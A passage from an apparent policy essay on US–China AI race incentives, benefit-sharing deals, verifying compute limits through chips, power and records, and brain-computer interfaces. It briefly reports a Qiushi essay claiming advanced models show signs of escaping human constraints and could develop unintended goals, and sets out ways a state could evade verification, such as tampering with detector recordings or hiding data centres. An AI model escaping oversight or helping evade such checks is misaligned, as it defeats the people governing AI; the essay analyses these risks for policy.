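That conclusion would change if a second racer made the world more dangerous. Suppose one racer brings a 15% chance of catastrophe and two bring 25%. A state whose equal rival is racing would then stay out if *C* was above 3.75. Whether joining a race adds to the danger or only changes who causes it probably depends on whether the losing state's AI could also escape control.

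Treating the race as having two players is a fair approximation for now, since Chinese and American companies build nearly all the most capable models. But neither government fully controls its companies, so there may be more than two players, and in the older model five bitter teams did much worse than two. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although an American president faces an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about a catastrophe ten years away.

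The models do not prove that states will cooperate. They do refute the claim that states must race whatever they believe about the danger.

### A bargain before anyone wins

Rivals might also agree to share what the winner gets. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China promise now that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a state should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them.

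Whether a state prefers a sure 20% share to a 20% chance of everything depends on how much it dislikes risk. If its satisfaction is the square root of its share, the sure 20% gives √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 on average. A risk-neutral state, whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its share, would find the two equally good.

If each state values a share of the prize by its square root, there is plenty of room for a deal. The weaker state, with a 20% chance of winning the race, would accept any sure share above 4%, and the stronger, with an 80% chance, would accept any above 64%. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gave the weaker state between 4% and 36% to racing. Two risk-neutral states would have no room for a deal unless the race itself could destroy the prize. If the risk of that were 15%, avoiding the race would save 15% of the prize's expected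 value for them to divide.

Overconfidence could prevent a deal. If both states thought they had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64%, for a total of at least 128%. To agree on the odds, they might have to reveal secrets that would help the other side. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could compare these secrets, report only the deal, and then forget the secrets.

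The larger difficulty is that the winner may break its promise to share. Suppose the United States wins and owes China 20%. Keeping the promise gives it a satisfaction of √0.8, or 0.89, and breaking it gives 1. If the American superintelligence is strong enough, China can do nothing about a broken promise. Chinese leaders can foresee this commitment problem, so they may refuse to slow down in return for the promise. Even a sincere American intention to keep it does not solve the problem, because a later president may not share that intention.

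MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could hold the winner of a race to a treaty. Two countries might build their automated armies to refuse orders to break the treaty, and let each other verify this. Or they might create "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement on behalf of both. Either arrangement would have to be working before one side pulled ahead, when AI might not yet be reliable enough to trust with an army. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that an agreement enforced by machines might persist even if both parties came to regret it.

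A cruder safeguard is to leave the loser able to hurt the winner. If Fearon is right that a large nuclear arsenal would survive a rival's superintelligence, China could enforce at least part of the bargain itself. It could also ask that some of the winner's essential chip factories stay in China.

The bargain also gets worse for the weaker side as the likely winner becomes clearer. If the stronger state's chance of winning rose from 80% to 99%, it would want at least 98% of everything, leaving its rival at most 2%. Governments that want such a deal should seek it while both still think they could lose.

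### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The game that states are in depends on what their leaders believe, and the evidence about Chinese leaders is mixed. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race nor a public Chinese effort to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created the story of such an effort almost entirely by themselves. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation.

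Official Chinese writing from earlier this year mostly fits this picture. Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a collection about what people need as AI grows stronger. In it, Yang Jianlei calls AI a new tool of production and dismisses talk of machines replacing humanity as a misunderstanding. He wants China to use AI throughout its factories, make its own advanced chips and move from following other countries to leading them. His plan for industrial leadership could still alarm Washington, but it does not include superintelligence.

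Yang also expects foreign restrictions to push China towards self-sufficiency in chips. In this security dilemma, the United States limits exports and China builds its own supply chain, each to protect itself, and American officials can then cite the new factories as evidence of a race.

Chinese companies also publish many of their best models. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a survey of AI development and governance, reports that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison. A state determined to gain a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its companies give such models to Americans. But publishing also helps a company that is behind win customers, and Beijing could forbid it if Chinese models took the lead.

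Some company leaders are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now take strong AI seriously but are less convinced about superintelligence. If he is right, they may be moving towards a danger they do not yet expect.

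### The Qiushi warning

On 16 November, Qiushi published the starkest warning about AI yet to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance, Qing (2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that AI might develop unintended goals during an intelligence explosion and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone. Qiushi repeated the warning eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract on the same challenges, which suggests that the editors stood by it.

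In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this looks like a rise in *C*. If Chinese leaders believe it, they have a reason to prefer a mutual pause whether or not they trust Americans. But the essay may express only the journal's view, as jacquesthibs points out, and it does not call for a slowdown.

The remedies are also much milder than the warning. A second extract, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), on building a fair system of global AI governance, calls for firm red lines and for AI to remain under human control. It recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. It also defends each country's right to choose how it governs AI and opposes a single model. A government that held these views might sign an agreement on limits but would probably reject one on humanity's destination.

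Qing blames the loss of trust on countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, plainly meaning the United States. A sceptic could read the essay as an attempt to gain chips and influence. It may be both that and a sincere warning, since a government can fear a technology and still want more of it.

### American words and money

American leaders talk about a race far more openly. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and Trump still talks about winning it. He announced Stargate, a private project to build $500 billion worth of AI data centres, at the White House. Zhou describes it as an American attempt to secure a lasting advantage. Chinese officials who see it that way would have a reason to hurry, whatever the investors intended.

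The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the superpowers are already in a barely controlled race, limited only by money and physical resources (Ferguson, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). His description fits the companies' spending better than it fits what is known of either government's aims. Two countries can build data centres as fast as possible because they expect profits, without either planning to dominate the other. But each still has to guess what its rival will do with the machines.

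Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is rising and will make a moratorium easier. Much of their evidence about governments is from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so concern among experts and the public does not reliably become policy.

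The US and China have since moved somewhat towards cooperation. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds little, and neither government has offered to slow down. Trump has also said that superintelligence "may be too super". If he means it, he has begun to worry about the technology itself as well as about who gets it first.

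## Could an agreement be checked and enforced?

A government willing to stop if its rival stopped would still need a way to verify that the rival had. Inspectors would have to find out whether a country's declared computers are doing what it says they are, and whether it has undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined both tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assuming that a whole government might be trying to deceive the inspectors. They found a plausible countermeasure to every trick they could think of, but many depend on equipment that nobody has yet built or seriously tried to defeat.

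| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Large numbers of new chips going astray | Chips sold before tracking began | Location checks demonstrated |
| Power use | Big undeclared data centres, and some disguised training | Small, buried or scattered sites | Satellites now, chip sensors still experimental |
| Training records | False claims about a declared model | Anything done on undeclared machines | A few years away, with serious effort |
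| Insiders | Any violation that enough people know about | Work by a small, loyal group | Usable now |

### Following the chips

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Inspectors could count chips as they left TSMC's factories, then visit random samples throughout their working lives to check whether they were still where their owners said.

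Smugglers already evade export controls, which are a weaker version of this system. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that smuggling routes usually run through several countries, and that the American agency that enforces export controls has too few resources to trace them. A treaty would make smuggling harder because the buyer's government, which has no reason to help enforce export controls, would have promised to open its warehouses to inspection.

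Timing a chip's replies could also help to show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says that engineers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to build in some check of this kind. In July, senators expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

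Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it, since a company in Shanghai can rent computers in Malaysia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November therefore requires licences for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). China would hardly trust a location tracker that Americans had designed to keep chips out of China, so a treaty would need one that both governments had taken apart and approved.

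The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If 1% of them were missing from a register, about 40,000 chips would be untracked. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second when it runs efficiently, so 40,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

### Watching the power

An H100 chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about as much electricity as an average American home. A hundred thousand of them need a power supply as large as a city's, which is hard to hide from satellites. Infrared cameras can pick up the heat even if the owner has declared nothing. But heavy electricity use does not prove that anyone is training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can look much the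 same from outside.

Inspectors inside a building can do better. Software that also reads network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though only when operators weren't trying to disguise it. Disguised training is the more important test. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and trained a detector on readings from permitted work. The detector then flagged at least 99.9% of the readings from forbidden training, including training disguised in several ways.

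That is a very good result for one chip running a small model. However, the detector learns from recordings, and an operator who tampered with them could make it overlook hidden training without raising any alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings as well as the chip. The detector also gave one false alarm in about nine hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce more than a hundred false alarms an hour, and inspectors would need a way to dismiss them without also dismissing a real one.

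Sensors don't help with a data centre that nobody has found. Baker and colleagues mention that data centres could be hidden underground or under water, and that training could be spread over many small clusters. These methods cost more and usually involve outside contractors, who may reveal the project.

### Checking the records

While a model trains, its developer can save the data, the code and a series of partly trained copies. Inspectors could choose some stretches of the training at random, repeat them on computers they trust, and check whether each result nearly matches the saved copy. If a company has faked 5% of the stretches and inspectors repeat 100, the chance that they miss every fake is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the company has faked only 1%, that chance rises to 37%, and inspectors would need to repeat several hundred stretches to be reasonably sure of catching a fake.

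The calculation assumes that repeating the recorded work always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might prepare data or code that lets a false record pass, and that nobody has a complete set of tests to catch this.

Companies and armies will also refuse to hand their models to foreign inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that rival governments jointly build a data centre that both have checked. Inspectors' programs could examine a model there and report only whether it complied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The device exists only as a design, and it would not find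 undeclared data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

In principle, the chips could keep the records and sign them so that nobody could alter them. The British AI Security Institute has already used chSecurity features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But these features have a poor history. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024, and engineers can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

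Some agreements need less precision than others. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing and let auditors check how much of it goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when a company slows down. They admit that companies could cheat too easily with simple logs, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20% might be at 26%, still a large slowdown.

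The same error would ruin a ban, because 6% of a company's 100,000 H100s is 6,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months.

Outsiders may soon get some practice checking an AI company's records. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic reported how it divides its computing and said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Even accurate records would not settle whether a model is dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which outlines ways to verify AI agreements, says that AI's abilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

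### People who might talk

OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 contributors to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. With only 20 people, it would fall to 18%. A government that wants to cheat therefore has reason to keep the project small and choose people it trusts.

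Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that inspectors will depend on them if states need verification soon. Baker and colleagues propose rewarding whistleblowers and having every employee meet inspectors regularly in person, so that the authorities could not easily tell who had talked. States can also use spies, who do not need the other government's permission. Smaller countries without good spies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

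This evidence may get worse as AI improves, because a laboratory needs fewer people when AI does most of its research. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AIs that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A cheating government would try to remove that training first, but it would need people to remove it, and those people could report the cheating.

### The same result with fewer chips

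This equipment is meant to detect large projects, but better methods keep reducing the computing a project needs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said the same and added that people often overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses. A treaty that banned training above 10²⁶ operations would have allowed these models, some of which were among the most capable in the world when they appeared.

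If each year researchers find ways to do the same task with a sixth of the computing, a task that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 6²). The table also shows a threefold yearly gain, the rate Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty.

| Years from now | Operations at a sixfold gain | H100s to finish in three months | H100s at a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
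| 0 | 10²⁶ | 12,700 | 12,700 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 350 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 59 | 470 |

At the start, a hidden project needs as much electricity as a small town. Two years later it needs about as much as a large block of flats, and satellites are no longer much use for finding it. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the task also falls below the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations after about two years and seven months. At that rate, after three years, the sixteen H100s that the draft lets anyone own undeclared could finish it in eleven months.

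backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power, and fears that small unmonitored clusters may already be dangerous. A reply there points out that "most" Claude models may not include the largest ones. That makes the present less alarming, but if efficiency keeps improving, it delays the problem by only a year or two.

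The table is also based on two pessimistic assumptions. The first is that a secret project would have all the best methods, even though companies try to keep these from each other. The second is that researchers would keep finding new methods at the same rate under a treaty, even though they need chips to test their ideas and inspectors would be watching most of the chips.

### Limits that fall

Scher and colleagues say that the parties to the draft treaty could change its limit at any time. To match a sixfold yearly gain, they would have to cut the limit of 10²⁴ operations to 1.7 × 10²³ after one year, 2.8 × 10²² after two and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. The last figure is less than half the level at which the draft now begins to require monitoring, and sixteen H100s could reach it in between three and four days. Inspectors would soon have to visit university departments as well as giant data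 centres, so lowering the limit gains a few years at most.

The treaty would then depend on its restrictions on research, which would not have to work perfectly. If they cut the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a task that now needs 10²⁶ operations would take more than eleven years to fall below 10²⁴. But satellites can't detect ideas, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Violations by a small team with a good idea could be the hardest to catch.

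AI companies have begun to discuss a limit that more efficient training would not weaken in this way. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text. A model with a lower loss is likely to be more capable. A company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Two models with the same loss would face the same limit, even if one took a sixth as much computing to train as the other.

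Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered by publishing Anthropic's curve, including three unreleased models. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it measures only the first stage of training, so a developer could keep to the limit and still make its model much better at hacking in the second stage. Inspectors would also have to be sure that the company had shown them its best model. A limit on loss therefore works better among companies that already share their results than against a government that hides them.

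### Three earlier attempts

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic weapons to the United Nations. The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once international control was working, and wanted no country to be able to veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The plan failed because each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first.

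The United States leads in AI today, as it led in nuclear weapons then. An agreement under which China opened its laboratories while American companies kept training would probably fail for the same reason. The limits Scher and colleagues propose would bind both countries, which avoids the worst of this problem. But a halt would preserve the American lead, and Chinese negotiators might ask for something in return.

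The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is much more encouraging. Nearly every country belongs to it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. Inspecting the world's large data centres would be a job of roughly similar size.

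For two decades, though, the inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. Iraq was a member and let them visit its declared sites while it worked on a bomb in other places, sometimes in other buildings on the same sites. The outside world learned the extent of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Six years later the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access in the countries that accept it. AI inspectors would need similar powers from the start. They would probably also need tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker and colleagues note have often alerted the IAEA to violations.

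The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, joined it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

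The calculation for GPT-4 implies that a secret shared by tens of thousands of people should have been impossible to keep. But it assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, and the Soviet scientists did not. They all faced the same secret police, and most had been told that the Americans were cheating too. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers in China, or in a secret American military programme, could fail for the same reason, so physical inspections would matter most where people were most afraid to speak.

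AI differs from all three cases because the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year, which makes an agreement harder to check over time. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen like this, so enrichment plants were still worth looking for decades after inspections began.

### What members could do about a cheat

Inspectors will usually find something ambiguous, such as a missing log or a room they may not enter. Baker and colleagues list increasingly harsh responses: asking for an explanation, investigating, demanding closer monitoring, pausing the suspicious computers, and imposing partial penalties. For serious violations, they mention sanctions, chip embargoes and, if the agreement shares AI's benefits, cutting off the violator's share.

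Chips could automate some of this. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, so inspectors could shut down a hidden data centre without knowing where it was. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down a country's hospitals and banks if they ran on the same chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of this power. In an agreement between two rivals, this would give the accused a veto, one of the things Baruch and the Soviet Union could not agree on.

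If nothing else worked, members might consider an attack. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two main exceptions:

- The Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to peace. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto this, so the Council could not authorise an attack on either of the countries that matter most for AI.
- A state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

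Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the model may later become very dangerous. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The test they often quote comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain after a raid in 1837, and it requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government could perhaps meet that test if a rival's AI was about to disable its defences, but it could hardly do so months earlier, when bombing the data centre would be most useful.

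Israel claimed a broader right of self-defense in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and said it was preventing a future attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Most lawyers still reject a right to strike at a threat that is not yet imminent, though a few powerful governments have claimed one.

A treaty can change this only a little. The draft by Scher and colleagues would permit attacks as a last resort, and a member could be said to have consented to them by signing. Lawyers dispute whether a government can consent so far in advance, and whether it can withdraw its consent when an attack is imminent. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a country that never joined, and members' duties under the UN Charter override their duties under any other agreement. Bombing an outsider's data centre without the Security Council's approval would therefore almost certainly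 be illegal.

Measures short of force are easier to justify legally. A state harmed by a serious breach can usually suspend its own obligations under the treaty. It can also respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as they are proportionate and do not involve force. It might freeze the violator's assets or stop delivering chips. Secretly corrupting a training run is harder to classify. It may not count as force but may still violate the other country's sovereignty, and lawyers have not agreed on where the limits are.

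Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the industry's own warnings make international legal work on AI urgent. Governments that want a lawful way to stop a dangerous project will have to negotiate one before they need it. But law would not restrain a government that believed a rival was about to rule the world, so those who favour deterrence do not base their argument on legality.

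### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Current diplomacy is far from any of this. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, but did not explain which incidents a government should report or how much to tell the other side (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).

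It is unclear whether the two sides mean the same thing by the dialogue's name. The White House says they agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but in November the Chinese party journal Qiushi still used 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. A treaty would need to define the term, because a limit on "super intelligence" could cover a spam filter in Trump's usage, while most researchers would expect it to cover only machines that do not exist yet.

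Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Shared testing methods would help a later agreement, because inspectors on both sides would at least know how to recognize a dangerous result.

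Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most definite guardrail they agreed on is a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent said covers any "major military operation" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Xi and President Biden's 2024 promise, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

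The promise would also be very hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons, since armies do not let rivals inspect their drones. Even an inspector in the command room might not be able to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved the machine's suggestion. Both countries have their own reasons to keep the promise, because no general wants a computer to start a war by mistake, and those reasons may be more effective than inspections.

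The United States and China are moving apart on access to chips. The new American rule on rented computing, which took effect on the day the leaders met, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, but reports no settlement of the dispute over chips. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

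IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. The two governments could begin with a trial at one data centre in each country, without committing to a limit. If they later wanted a limit quickly, they would already know which sensors worked.

At the United Nations, more countries are asking for restraint. Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, describes one week in September in *Statement*. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling". Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, and António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards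 and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre complained that the week produced few practical measures.

Nearly all of this concerns limits, and the military promise is the only limit that the American and Chinese leaders are reported to have accepted in any detail. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods restrict nothing, but they could help states keep limits they adopt later. Shares come up in calls at the UN to build AI capacity in poorer countries and in the dispute over chips, where the United States is trying to keep China's share small. None of the talks has put humanity's destination on the agenda. The declaration on human control comes closest, because a country that kept it permanently could never hand its government over to machines. But its signatories could still disagree about everything else, including whether the humans in control should have computers implanted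 in their brains.

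## Do brain-computer interfaces and enhanced humans pose the same problem?

So far, the people with brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are patients, most of whom cannot move or speak normally. One is a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. After he joined an American trial in 2023, surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he has lived with them.

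Suppose he wants to tell his family "I am getting hot". When he tries to say it, the neurons that used to move his lips and tongue fire in a particular pattern. Wires carry the signals through his skin to a computer. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. If the sounds could be either "hot" or "hat", the rest of the sentence usually makes clear which he meant. The computer displays the words and can read them out in an imitation of the voice he had before his illness.

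He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. He rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right and corrected another 13%. When he read sentences aloud from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right, but his speed was only about 31 words a minute. Mouthing them silently was faster but less accurate.

The decoder works on attempted movements, which are easier to read than thoughts. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a word can be active in someone's brain while they are reading it, suppressing it or still choosing between it and another. A more sensitive implant would pick up more of these words, and the user would still have to confirm which ones they meant.

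### Implants in 2026

Very few people have a BCI. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and a broader count of 214. Elon Musk's company Neuralink says it has worked with more than 30 participants, so the world total is probably still in the hundreds.

In October, Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Neuralink did not say what task the participant was doing. A month earlier, its competitor Paradromics reported that its first participant had used an implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

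China was the first country to approve an implanted BCI for sale. Its regulator registered Neuracle's NEO system on 13 March, and surgeons in Shanghai implanted the first commercial one on 13 July (Liu 2026, *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*). NEO, whose electrodes lie outside the brain's protective membrane, helps people with impaired hands move their hands using an external device. A second Chinese implant entered fast-track review in July (Qi 2026, *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*).

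The United States is at an earlier stage. In November the Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device, but the implant is still experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). In 2025 the agency cleared Precision Neuroscience's thin film of electrodes to be implanted for up to 30 days.

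All these devices restore a lost ability or partly replace it. No implant is known to have raised anyone's thinking above the normal human range. An experiment published in 2018 came closest. Researchers at Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California stimulated the memory centres of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains, and the patients' scores on a short-term memory test rose by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may only have brought them closer to normal.

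Speed comparisons can also make a speech implant seem superhuman when it is slower than ordinary speech. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives a record of 78 words a minute for such an implant, compared with 36 for typing on a smartphone, but a healthy person can talk to the phone at about 160. Speech implants also send nothing back into the brain, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, so they cannot teach their users anything.

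Healthy people would also have to accept the surgery. Xing and colleagues report that 14 participants in the BrainGate trials had 68 device-related problems, six of them serious, in 12,203 days of use. On average, each person had roughly two problems a year, mostly irritated skin, and one serious problem every five and a half years. Someone who cannot speak may gladly take that risk, but an engineer who can already type would want a large benefit in return.

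### Ten bits a second

Musk hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people keep up with AI. He thinks people's brains are fast but their fingers are slow, and has said that "we have a bandwidth problem".

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the fingers are not to blame. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist produces two words a second, at about five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

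2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

The same formula gives rough figures for other ways of producing English, if we ignore mistakes:

| | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| The man with ALS, at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's participant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

A better implant might move a paralysed person to the bottom of this table. It could go much further only if its user could decide what to say much faster than people do now.

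Taking in information seems to be just as slow. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, and since it has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, he absorbed nearly 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would be fast enough.

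*Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* is a reply from Paradromics, a company that promotes faster implants. It counts 14 major groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second, which comes to 465 bits a second. This is a fair argument for giving a high-capacity implant to someone who hopes to walk or play the piano again. But the calculation counts every joint position as a separate choice. A practiced pianist decides to play a phrase without choosing each finger movement, so most of those 465 bits are not decisions.

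Jiang accepts that nobody has measured whether people think faster than they can express their thoughts. He also doubts that an implant could copy a skill from one person to another, because a pianist's brain activity, for example, is suited to that pianist's own hands.

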